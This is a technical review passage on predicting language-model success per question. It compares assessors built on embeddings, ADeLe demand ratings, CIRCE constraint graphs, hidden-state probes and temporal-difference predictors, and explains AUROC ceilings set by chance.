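Questions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the assessor mostly learns which kinds of question the target model gets wrong. Suppose the model missed 70% of past questions about contract law and 10% of those about geography. A new contract law question will have an embedding close to those of the old ones, so the assessor predicts a low chance of success. This works as long as difficulty correlates with subject and wording. But changing one number in an arithmetic problem can make it much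 harder while barely changing its embedding.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe on a large scale. They collected 41 models' graded answers to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects with up to ten options per question. The models ranged from one with 410 million parameters to GPT-4o. They turned each question into numbers in four ways: an OpenAI embedding, two older kinds of word vector (Word2Vec and fastText), and counts of short word sequences. For each model, they trained three classifiers on each of these four representations, which gave 492 pairs of a model and an assessor.

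Most of the 492 had AUROCs close to 0.5, some were below it, and the best were near 0.7. No way of representing the text was consistently better than the others, so the OpenAI embedding had no general advantage over counting word sequences. People don't seem to be much better at predicting a model's success. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which people who tried to predict GPT-4's successes did only marginally better than guessing.

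Weak target models probably explain some of the poor scores. A model that mostly guesses among ten options gets its right answers by luck, so a description of the question can't predict which ones it will get right. Consistent with this, the high AUROCs all came from models with high accuracy. The OpenAI embeddings gave better probabilities than the simpler representations for those models but worse ones for the weak models, which suggests that the assessors had fitted noise in the training data.

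### How many questions the operator can accept

AUROC doesn't measure how many questions an operator can safely give the model, so PredictaBoard has a second measure, the *predictably valid region*. It ranks the questions by predicted success, accepts them from the top down, and finds the largest accepted group in which the model's error rate stays within a chosen limit. The region is that group's share of all the questions.

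Suppose an assessor ranks ten questions, and the model gets the first four right, the fifth wrong, the sixth and seventh right, the eighth wrong, the ninth right and the tenth wrong. The model's error rate is 30%. With a limit of 20%, the operator can accept the top seven questions, which include one error. Accepting an eighth would raise the error rate to 25%. With a limit of 10%, the operator can accept only the top four. Tightening the limit shrinks the accepted region from 70% of the questions to 40%, even though this assessor's AUROC is 0.81, well above that of PredictaBoard's best assessors.

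The real assessors showed the same pattern. The most accurate model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so reaching 80% took only a little filtering. At limits of 10% and 5%, the region shrank drastically, and at stricter limits it was close to zero for every pair. The order of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair for an application that can tolerate more errors may not be the best for a stricter one. These figures are slightly too high because the cut-off was chosen on the same test questions used to measure the region, whereas an operator has to fix it in advance.

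The predictably valid region depends by design on both the model and the assessor. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so ranking models by predictability alone would put it first, even though its region is empty.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst prediction mistakes for their best pair at the 20% limit, GPT-4o with a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings. The questions that GPT-4o missed despite high scores from the assessor were short, and many looked straightforward. The questions it got right despite low scores were very long, and many were about law or engineering. One of these, about a Detroit shop owner who carried his cash receipts to Canada without reporting them, had been given a 35% chance of a correct answer.

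They conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and that GPT-4o was at fault for failing easy questions. But the pattern also fits an assessor that has learned to lower its estimates for long legal questions and has little information about what makes a particular one hard.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces the embedding with numbers that a person can interpret. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, and a random forest predicts success from the ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, describes the method and tests it on 15 models.

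Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

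A typical grade-school problem from GSM8K gets a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for logical reasoning and a 0 for inductive reasoning. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her knowing might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o assigned the ratings using a written rubric with three example questions for each level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

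The team then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and fitted a separate forest for each of the 15 models. They compared this approach with a forest that used GloVe embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed vector, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text. The preprint also gives the training times. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate target models.

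| Assessor | AUROC | Calibration error | Training time per target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on ADeLe ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |
| Random forest on GloVe embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 160 seconds on the same processor |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.043 | 300 hours on one GPU |

Using the ratings, the forest ranks questions as well as the fine-tuned model does, and its probabilities are much better calibrated. Its AUROC falls to 0.75 on benchmarks not in the training data.

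These AUROCs are much higher than PredictaBoard's, but the test data combine very different benchmarks, as Zhang and colleagues' data did. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27% on the chemistry benchmark, 34% on Olympiad mathematics and 99% on date arithmetic, so a predictor can order many pairs of questions correctly just by identifying the benchmark each question comes from. This is probably why even the GloVe embeddings reached 0.805. Ranking questions within a single benchmark is harder, and is often closer to what an operator with one kind of task needs.

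The training time also understates the computation needed to use ADeLe, because it leaves out the ratings. Every new question needs all 18 before the forest can score it. The researchers had GPT-4o reason before each rating and allowed it up to 1,000 tokens of output, so rating an easy question could take more computation than answering it. A cheaper model could do the rating. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement index of 0.74 and led to moderately worse predictions, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o. Fewer ratings may also be enough, since the preprint reports comparable results from only six of the dimensions.

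Other studies can reuse these ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, takes them as inputs for its pre-generation assessors.

### Turning a problem into a graph

CIRCE, a method from Hong and colleagues, extracts from a problem's text how its parts depend on each other, and uses this structure to predict a language model's success. Embeddings and ratings don't directly represent this structure. Computer scientists have known for decades that it affects how hard constraint problems, such as seating guests or scheduling shifts, are for conventional solvers.

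Consider one of their examples, a GSM8K question about the cost of 850 kilograms of coal in 50-kilogram bags at 18 dollars each. CIRCE processes it in four steps:

1. A fairly cheap language model, Qwen3.8-27B, translates the question into a fixed format that lists the variables, the constraints and what the question asks for. The instructions forbid it to solve the problem. Here the variables are the total weight $W$, the number of bags $B$ and the cost $C$, and the constraints are $W = 850$, $50B = W$ and $C = 18B$.
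2. An ordinary program checks the format and compiles it into a graph. Each variable becomes a node, each constraint becomes another node, and lines connect each constraint to the variables it mentions. The question itself also gets a node, connected here to $C$.
3. CIRCE converts the graph into a fixed list of numbers.
4. Boosted trees, fitted to the target model's past results, turn those numbers into a success probability.

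The coal problem's graph is a short chain in which each quantity depends on one other. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the target models, solved the problem in all ten attempts. CIRCE predicted a probability of success of 0.67 or 0.74, depending on the version, while the assessors based on embeddings, demand ratings and hidden states predicted between 0.25 and 0.42.

The intermediate format in the first step matters because language models make mistakes when they write graphs directly. On 200 problems that ask for a route visiting every point exactly once (a Hamiltonian path), the graph was correct 68% of the time when the model wrote it directly, and 92.5% of the time when the model wrote the variables and constraints and the compiler built the graph from them.

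There are two ways to do the third step. The simpler version, CIRCE-Stats, computes 41 statistics, such as the number of nodes, the average number of connections per node, and how often each logical operator appears. The other version, CIRCE-GNN, uses a graph neural network, which gives each node a list of 64 numbers describing its type and then updates every list six times using the lists of neighbouring nodes. One update is

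$$m_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_u + e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(h_v + \mathrm{MLP}((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + m_v)\big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the list for node $v$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ describes the type of connection. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, MLP is a small neural network, $\epsilon$ is an adjustable constant, and LN rescales the result. After one update, a node's list contains information about its immediate neighbours, and after six, about nodes up to six steps away. CIRCE then summarises all the lists with their sum, average and standard deviation, and adds a separate sum for the question's node.

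The network's weights can come from pretraining without graded answers, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the graphs of 5,200 other problems. Random weights work nearly as well. They usually still give different outputs for differently connected nodes, and the boosted trees can then learn which differences matter.

### CIRCE's results on seven benchmarks

Hong and colleagues tested CIRCE on four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They used 200 problems from each of seven benchmarks covering logic, optimisation and mathematics. Each model answered every problem ten times, which gave 56,000 answers. For each model and benchmark, the team trained on about 160 problems, tested on the other 40 or so, and rotated until every problem had been in a test set.

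The table averages the results over all 28 combinations of model and benchmark. The constant predictor always gives the average success rate from its training problems.

| Predictor | AUROC | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.450 | 0.481 |
| Model's own stated probability | 0.591 | 0.466 |
| OpenAI embedding, following PredictaBoard | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| ADeLe ratings by GPT-6 Sol | 0.691 | 0.484 |
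| CIRCE-Stats | 0.703 | 0.431 |
| CIRCE-GNN, random weights | 0.727 | 0.423 |
| CIRCE-GNN, pretrained | 0.730 | 0.421 |

Among the earlier methods, ADeLe has the highest AUROC, at 0.691, and the embedding has the lowest negative log-likelihood, at 0.465. ADeLe's probabilities, however, are slightly worse than the constant predictor's. Pretrained CIRCE does better than both methods, with an AUROC of 0.730 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.421. Its lead over ADeLe is modest but fairly consistent, with a higher AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations. The choice of final classifier makes little difference. On Qwen3.5-9B, a hidden-state method had a worse negative log-likelihood than the constant predictor.

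The small training sets put the embedding at a disadvantage. With 3,072 numbers per question and only 160 questions, the fitted classifier sometimes didn't use the embedding at all. For Inkling on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.4813, the same as the constant predictor's, and their negative log-likelihoods differed by only 0.0001. (A constant can score below 0.5 here because the groups take turns as the test set. When a test group contains more successes, the remaining training problems contain fewer, so the constant for that group is lower.) More training data might help the embedding, although PredictaBoard's assessors trained on thousands of questions and still rarely reached an AUROC of 0.7.

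A more important gap is that no baseline predicts from prompt length or puzzle size alone. Several of the benchmarks contain puzzles of different sizes, and bigger puzzles usually have longer descriptions and more constraints. Some of CIRCE's success could come from measuring puzzle size, which prompt length might measure almost as well with almost no computation.

The results also vary across benchmarks. For pretrained CIRCE, the AUROC ranges from 0.59 for Inkling on SATBench, which consists of logic puzzles, to 0.87 for Qwen3.8-27B on a set of optimisation problems. The low figure means little, because only 33 of Inkling's 2,000 SATBench answers were wrong. On GSM8K, three of the models had to answer within 128 tokens, so CIRCE may have been predicting which answers would be cut off. But GPT-6 Luna had no such limit, and CIRCE predicted its GSM8K results at least as well, with an AUROC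 of 0.75 compared with 0.72 to 0.73 for the others.

### Asking the model for its own estimate

The simplest way to get a prediction from a closed model is to ask for one. Hong and colleagues showed each model the problem, told it not to work out the solution, and asked for the probability that it would answer correctly. They then used the training problems to recalibrate the stated probabilities.

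On average, the models' estimates were only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.591, but the results varied widely. For Qwen3.8-27B, the AUROC was 0.88 on the optimisation problems, slightly above pretrained CIRCE's, and 0.50 on GSM8K. One possible reason is that the models used the same reasoning settings for estimating as for answering. Reasoning was on for the optimisation problems, so the model could have started solving them despite the instructions, and it was off for GSM8K. The settings can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning was also on for SATBench, where the AUROC was 0.49.

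*RPRA* (2026) found similar variation when it asked models to predict the score another language model would give their answers. Accuracy differed greatly between datasets, reasoning models were often more accurate, and smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Because the dataset mattered so much, the study also gave each model a "report card" listing its most common score on each dataset, which provides some of the information that an assessor gets from its training labels.

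Asking also costs a call to the target model, which may be the expensive model that the operator wanted to avoid running.

### Two puzzles with the same clues

One pair of problems from the logical-deduction benchmark shows what summary statistics can miss. Both puzzles are about the same seven golfers, and both give the same six clues:

- Amy finished last.
- Ana finished third-to-last.
- Eve finished third.
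- Eli finished above Dan.
- Dan finished above Ada.
- Ada finished above Mel.

The first puzzle is to work out who finished last. The first clue gives the answer, Amy, and Qwen3.5-9B got it right in all ten attempts. The second puzzle is to work out who finished second-to-last, and no clue gives the answer directly. Eve, Ana and Amy finished third, fifth and seventh, which leaves first, second, fourth and sixth for the other four. The last three clues put those four in the order Eli, Dan, Ada, Mel, so Mel is sixth. Qwen3.5-9B got this wrong in all ten attempts.

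| | Who finished last? | Who finished second-to-last? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CIRCE-Stats prediction | 0.366 | 0.503 |
| Pretrained CIRCE-GNN prediction | 0.804 | 0.282 |

The two graphs have the same number of nodes and the same operators, and 40 of the 41 statistics are identical. CIRCE-Stats therefore has almost nothing to distinguish them by, and it ranks them in the wrong order. A text embedding would probably have the same problem, because the puzzles differ by only a few words.

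The important difference is where the question connects to the graph. In the first puzzle, the question's node connects to the node for last place, which connects to the clue about Amy. After one update, the list for last place contains information from that clue, and after two, the question's list does too. In the second puzzle, the question connects to sixth place, which has no such clue. CIRCE-GNN keeps a separate sum for the question's node, which preserves this difference in the final summary.

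The wrong ranking from CIRCE-Stats may also have another cause. Hong and colleagues kept related problems together when dividing the data for SATBench and for FOLIO, a set of logic problems based on short stories, but not for this benchmark. One golfer puzzle could therefore have been in the training data when the other was in the test set. Because the two have nearly identical statistics and opposite outcomes, training on one would push the prediction for the other in the wrong direction. The researchers also picked this pair to illustrate the graph network's advantage. Broader evidence comes from the average over the benchmark's 200 problems and all four models, where pretraining and the graph network together raise the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.76.

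### Where a constraint graph is worth its cost

CIRCE works only when the text of the problem states the constraints. A trivia question has none to extract, and in many practical tasks, finding the constraints is part of the work. The graph also can't show that a particular model is likely to misread a question. The researchers suggest combining the graph with features from the model's internal state, but they have not yet tried this.

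CIRCE's other limitation is that it needs a language-model call before it can predict anything. For the coal problem, the translation runs to dozens of lines of structured text, longer than the 128 tokens that three of the models had for their answers. The translator, Qwen3.8-27B, is also three times the size of Qwen3.5-9B, so for that model, generating an answer would often take less compute than predicting whether it will be right.

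Translating a task into a graph is more worthwhile when the target model is large or reasons at length, or when an operator is choosing among several models. The graph doesn't depend on which model will answer, so separate predictors for each candidate can use the same translation. An embedding can be reused in the same way and takes far less compute, so it is the natural first thing to try when there are plenty of graded answers and difficulty varies mainly by subject.

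## Linear models, neural networks and boosted trees compared

The predictor takes hidden states, embeddings or graph features as a list of numbers, and its last step is always a formula that turns the list into a probability. This formula is usually logistic regression. Neural networks and boosted trees can represent patterns that logistic regression can't, but most direct comparisons show little gain from them, and a neural network trained on only a few hundred labels sometimes does much worse.

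### What a linear formula cannot represent

In a linear formula, each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic questions right with a calculator and 40% without one, but 40% of trivia questions right with the calculator and 90% without. If the subject and the presence of the calculator are each coded as 0 or 1, any linear formula gives the two 90% cases the same total score as the two 40% cases, so it can't rank both 90% cases above both 40% cases.

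Milder interactions between features hurt a linear model less. If a language model fails mainly on long questions about law, a linear formula can lower the score for length and for law separately, and long legal questions will still get the lowest scores. The formula will score short legal questions too low, but this will barely reduce the AUROC.

A two-layer neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), gets around the restriction by computing new features first:

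$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + c_1), \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(w_2 \cdot z + c_2)$$

Each number in $z$, called a hidden unit, is a weighted sum of the inputs with negative values replaced by zero. The second layer is a logistic regression on those units. Two units are enough for the calculator example. Let $a$ be 1 for arithmetic and 0 for trivia, and let $k$ be 1 with a calculator and 0 without. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-k)$ is 1 only for arithmetic without a calculator, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(k-a)$ is 1 only for trivia with one. A score of 2.2 minus 2.6 times their sum gives a 90% chance of success for arithmetic with a calculator and trivia without one, and 40% for the other two cases.

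This flexibility requires many more weights. For a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, a linear probe has 2,560 weights. An MLP with 256 hidden units, the size Lugoloobi and colleagues use, has 2,560 × 256 weights in its first layer and 655,873 parameters in total. With the 458 training tasks of their code experiment, that would be more than 1,400 parameters per label.

Both kinds of probe have more weights than labels, so both need the penalty on large weights. The MLP's training also stops once the validation loss has not improved for ten passes. In Di Cicco's code experiment, the combination of settings chosen most often in validation used the strongest of the five penalties, even though PCA had already cut the 2,560 numbers to at most a few hundred. With so few tasks, a very constrained formula tended to do best in validation.

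### How boosted trees work

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether a graph has more than 20 nodes, and gives a number at the end of each path, called a leaf. A boosted model adds up many small trees:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(u)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the feature list, $g_t$ is the $t$-th tree, $b$ is a starting score based on the average success rate, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training adds one tree at a time. Each step computes the gap between each question's observed success rate and the current prediction, fits a tree to those gaps, and adds $\eta$ times the tree's output to the score.

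Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5 and one leaf contains 20 questions with an average success rate of 0.8. The gaps in the leaf add up to 20 × 0.3 = 6. The standard rule divides this by the sum of $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ over the leaf, which is 5, plus a penalty of 1, so the leaf's value is 6/6 = 1. With a step size of 0.05, the tree raises the predicted probability for those questions from 0.5 to about 0.512, and later trees continue from there.

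Hong and colleagues use this step size with 50 or 100 very small trees. Each tree has at most three or five leaves, and each leaf must cover about 20 questions, which prevents a tree from isolating a handful of odd questions.

Trees can represent thresholds, such as a success rate that drops sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. They can also represent interactions, because a second split applies only within one branch of the first. They suit short lists of meaningful features but are probably a poorer match for hidden states. The useful signal in hidden states is often a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers, and a tree needs many splits to approximate such a sum because each split uses only one number.

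### Comparisons on graph features and embeddings

Hong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by keeping the features and data splits fixed and changing only the final classifier. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks and four target models. Higher AUROC and lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) are better.

| Classifier | 41 graph statistics: AUROC | NLL | Pretrained graph network: AUROC | NLL |
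|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.703 | 0.4311 | 0.730 | 0.4206 |
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.4339 | 0.720 | 0.4198 |
| MLP | 0.695 | 0.4341 | 0.721 | 0.4194 |

On the graph network's features, the boosted trees rank questions slightly better, while the linear model and the neural network give slightly better probabilities. Better features help more than a better classifier. Replacing the statistics with the graph network's features raises the AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 with every classifier, while the largest gap between classifiers on the same features is 0.01.

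Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained two assessors, logistic regression and boosted trees, on OpenAI embeddings of tens of thousands of TriviaQA questions. The trees beat logistic regression on held-out trivia for all six target models, by 0.04 to 0.09. But they did worse than logistic regression for every model on GSM8K and on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. The extra patterns the trees learned were real, since they held up on new trivia questions, but were apparently specific to TriviaQA.

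This result also changes how to read the study's main comparison, which includes only the logistic-regression assessor. For Llama 3.3 70B, the hidden-state probe beats that assessor on trivia, 0.826 to 0.759. Boosted trees trained on the embeddings reach 0.853, and they beat the probe on trivia for all six models. This doesn't show that embeddings contain more information than hidden states, because the probe was a simple difference-of-means classifier. A fair test would use the same classifier on both inputs.

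Research on routing has produced larger comparisons. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) gave every predictor the same text embedding of a question and had it predict how well each candidate model would answer, and at what cost. The scores are areas under a curve of performance against cost, on a scale up to 100, not AUROCs. Averaged over ten sets of candidate models, choosing at random scored 40.4 and perfect foresight scored 64.9. A linear model scored 53.1, an MLP 51.7, and more elaborate networks with attention at most 50.2.

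Li's favoured method was k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which has no weights. It finds the $k$ training questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's and averages their outcomes. With $k = 100$ it scored 52.7, about the same as the linear model, but with $k = 10$ only 49.2. A small $k$ makes the predictor more flexible, because each estimate reflects a smaller neighbourhood, but it also makes the estimate noisier.

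Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found much the same with 21 routing methods. On a benchmark with nine candidate models and about 23,000 training questions, kNN chose a model that answered correctly 68.4% of the time, an MLP 68.0%, and a method based on random forests 67.9%. Perfect choices would have reached 82.7%. This measure can hide differences between classifiers, because a router gets much of its accuracy just by learning which models are strongest overall. But the methods were also close on a finer measure. Among pairs of models where only one answered a question correctly, kNN ranked that model higher 66.5% of the time, and eleven other methods ranged from 63.7% to 66.7%.

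### Comparisons on hidden states

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes on the same hidden states. With majority-vote labels and the two Qwen2.5-Math models, the MLP scored about the same as the linear probe on MATH (0.834 against 0.838, and 0.846 against 0.845) and slightly worse on GSM8K. The results for greedy decoding are less useful because five of the six MLP scores in the appendix match the linear ones to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

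On LiveCodeBench, the linear probe was more dependable than the MLP and scored higher for all six model settings. Most of the gaps were between 0.01 and 0.08, but for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B the linear probe scored 0.91 and the MLP 0.56. That model solved 14% of the test tasks, so if the rate was similar in training, the MLP had only about 64 successes to learn from. The small number of successes can't fully explain the gap, since the MLP scored 0.89 for the 7B version, which solved 15%. The low score may have come from a single bad training run, or from a bad choice of layer based on 114 validation tasks.

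The main evidence for MLPs comes from GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, which makes success harder to read from the hidden state. For majority-vote success in mathematics, the MLP's average AUROC was 0.76 and the linear probe's was 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort but is no longer linear. The scores for each benchmark do not support this:

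| Benchmark | Test questions | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The MLP's entire gain over the linear probe comes from AIME, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems. This gives 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. The linear probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly and the MLP about 48, so the result depends entirely on where each probe ranked the two unsolved problems. The linear probe is better on the two large benchmarks.

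For success rates, the MLP did much worse at high effort. On the American Mathematics Competitions problems, its Spearman correlation with the observed rates was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.19 for prompt length alone. When the target was instead human difficulty, estimated from students' results on the same problems, the MLP reached 0.80 and the linear probe 0.83. Both targets used the same hidden states and 640 training problems, so the MLP could learn from that many examples when the labels were good. But the success rates at high effort came from only five answers per problem, and the model solved 84% of the problems by majority vote, so much of the variation in those labels was probably chance, which the MLP had enough capacity to fit.

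### Learning from every token: the temporal-difference predictor

An ordinary probe learns only from the state at the end of the prompt. The method in *The LLM Already Knows* also trains on the states that the model goes through while it writes its answer. For objective questions, the reward is zero until the response ends, then 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a state, $V(s_t)$, is the expected final reward from that point on. Before the last token, it satisfies

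$$V(s_t) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, the value of the first state, $V(s_0)$, equals the success probability.

A small two-layer network, $F$, estimates the value from the last layer's hidden state. It learns by temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that compares each estimate with the next one:

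$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} \gamma\, F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t) & \text{if the response continues} \\ \gamma \cdot \text{reward} - F(s_t) & \text{at the last token} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the sum of the squared errors $\delta_t^2$. Suppose the estimates for a three-state response are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the answer is right, and $\gamma$ is 1. The errors are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so each estimate should rise towards the next, and the last towards the final outcome of 1. An ordinary probe would compare the first estimate directly with the final outcome, giving an error of 0.5. For a new question, the method computes only $F(s_0)$.

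The advantage is that a 300-token response provides 300 training states. However, these states all share one grade, which reaches the first state only through a long chain of estimates that may be wrong.

The original experiments used two models that accept images as well as text. A question counted as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts. The table gives AUROCs, including for a more compute-intensive baseline that measures how much ten sampled answers agree.

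| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Answer agreement, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (images) | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.810 |
| ScienceQA | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.778 |
| MathVista (images) | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.787 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.808 | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| StrategyQA | 0.731 | 0.710 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.656 |

The results on the first three datasets are strong and show that the hidden states contain a useful signal. However, none of the baselines was an ordinary probe on the same states, so the results don't show whether temporal-difference learning extracts that signal better than logistic regression would. On GSM8K, the linear probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues scored 0.72 to 0.78 for the Qwen2.5-Math models, but the two studies used different models and labels.

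Hong and colleagues reran the method on Qwen3.5-9B and got poor results. Averaged over their seven benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.540 and its negative log-likelihood was 0.6125, worse than the 0.5703 from always predicting the average success rate. It ranked problems well only on the route-finding puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.704. They suspect it was trained on too few labels, about 160 problems per run compared with thousands in the original study.

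The shortage of training data seems to have been even worse than that, because the network had about 262,000 parameters and learned from a single graded response per problem, while the other trained predictors used success rates from ten. The rerun also had no ordinary probe for comparison, so we can't tell whether temporal-difference learning is weak or whether any network of this size would be hard to train on 160 responses.

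### How many labels a predictor needs

A simpler method can work with the same number of examples. The difference-of-means probe was already useful with 160 trivia questions, and its performance levelled off at about 2,560. It needs so few because it only estimates two averages, which become steadily more accurate as examples are added, however many numbers each hidden state contains. An MLP has to find a good combination of hundreds of thousands of weights. The tasks also differed, and success on trivia questions is probably easier to predict from a hidden state than success on logic puzzles.

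The figure of 160 is not a general rule, because larger models needed fewer examples and predicting success on simple arithmetic took the most. The trivia-trained probe performed close to chance on GSM8K however many trivia questions it was trained on. The number of questions can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. If a model solves 5% of its tasks, 160 labels include only about eight successes, too few for any classifier to learn much from.

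With a fixed number of answers to generate, an operator can either grade more questions or sample each one more often. *The LLM Already Knows* tested the second option on a small scale, and raising the number of attempts per question from three to six barely changed its classification score on MMBench, from 80.7 to 80.9 out of 100. The test is imperfect because a question counted as easy only if every attempt was correct, so extra attempts also made the definition stricter. But it suggests that adding questions is often more useful than adding attempts, unless the goal is to predict exact success rates.

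Li argues that kNN should need fewer examples than a trained network. In his theorem, the number required grows in proportion to $1/\delta^d$, where $\delta$ is the distance within which questions have similar outcomes and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings really vary. He estimates $d$ at between 2 and 28 for his text data. That range is too wide to settle whether kNN needs fewer examples, because halving $\delta$ multiplies the required number by 4 if $d$ is 2 and by about 268 million if $d$ is 28.

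Once there are thousands of labels, adding more helps little. When Lu and colleagues expanded their training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, the average accuracy of eight trained routers with fixed embeddings rose by only 0.47 percentage points. They also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts the embedding model and so adds far more capacity than a different classifier would. Fine-tuning added 0.42 points with the smaller training set and 0.72 with the larger one, so the extra capacity helped more when there was more data. Even so, kNN on fixed embeddings matched the fine-tuned routers' average accuracy of 69.4% when it had the same large training set and the larger of the two embedding models.

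With a few hundred graded answers, a difference-of-means probe or a heavily penalised logistic regression is therefore the sensible default. Boosted trees are worth trying on a short list of meaningful features, or on embeddings when there are many thousands of labels and future questions will resemble the labelled ones. An MLP on raw hidden states is worth using only if it beats the linear probe on held-out questions over several training runs, because a single run can fail as badly as the one for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

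## Whether the classifier detects self-knowledge or only the difficulty of the question

Changing the classifier rarely affects a predictor's accuracy much, so most of that accuracy must come from the information in the inputs. A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 may have found a sign in the hidden state that the model knows how to answer. Or the probe may have learned only that some kinds of question are hard, which a simple predictor could often infer from the text. The score alone is consistent with either explanation, though researchers have often described high scores as self-knowledge.

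A predictor that uses only the prompt, whether an assessor or a probe on prefill states, gives every attempt at a question the same score, so it can't predict which attempts will succeed.

### Splitting the AUROC by question

The AUROC is the share of success–failure pairs in the right order, with each tie counting as half. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the pairs in which both attempts are at the same question from those in which the questions differ. If $w$ is the share of same-question pairs, the overall average is the weighted average of the two groups:

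$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

A predictor that uses only the prompt gives both members of a same-question pair the same score. $A_{\text{same}}$ is therefore 0.5, and the overall AUROC can't exceed $1 - w/2$.

Many studies record only one outcome per question, so there are no same-question pairs, $w$ is zero, and the AUROC contains no evidence about individual attempts. Sampling more attempts changes this very little if all the pairs are averaged together. With 100 equally difficult questions and many attempts at each, only about 1% of the pairs come from the same question. To find out whether a predictor can distinguish between attempts on the same question, a researcher has to compute the AUROC within each question and then average the results.

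### The ceiling that chance sets

Randomness limits the AUROC even when $w$ is zero. As an illustration, suppose a test set has ten questions that a model solves with probability 0.9, ten with probability 0.5 and ten with probability 0.1. The model attempts each question once, and the results match the probabilities exactly, giving 9, 5 and 1 successes. That makes 15 successes, 15 failures and 225 pairs. A perfect predictor gives each question its true probability, and orders the pairs as follows:

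| | 1 failure at 0.9 | 5 failures at 0.5 | 9 failures at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 successes at 0.9** | 9 tied | 45 right | 81 right |
| **5 successes at 0.5** | 5 wrong | 25 tied | 45 right |
| **1 success at 0.1** | 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 9 tied |

In total, 171 pairs are in the right order, 43 are tied and 11 are in the wrong order, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{171 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 43}{225} \approx 0.86$$

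No predictor that uses only the prompt could be expected to do better on these questions, because the remaining errors are luck.

The same table can also describe three questions with ten attempts at each. The 43 ties are then the same-question pairs, so $w$ is 43/225, or 0.19. Of the other 182 pairs, 171 are in the right order, so $A_{\text{different}}$ is 0.94. The weighted average is again 0.86.

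The highest AUROC a predictor can reach depends on the mix of questions. If the model always solved half of them and never solved the rest, a perfect predictor would score 1. If it solved half with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, a perfect predictor would score only 0.60. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the predictor is poor or that the outcomes are mostly chance. For the same reason, comparing AUROCs across benchmarks or sampling settings can be misleading.

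### A probe that recognised the problem but not the attempt

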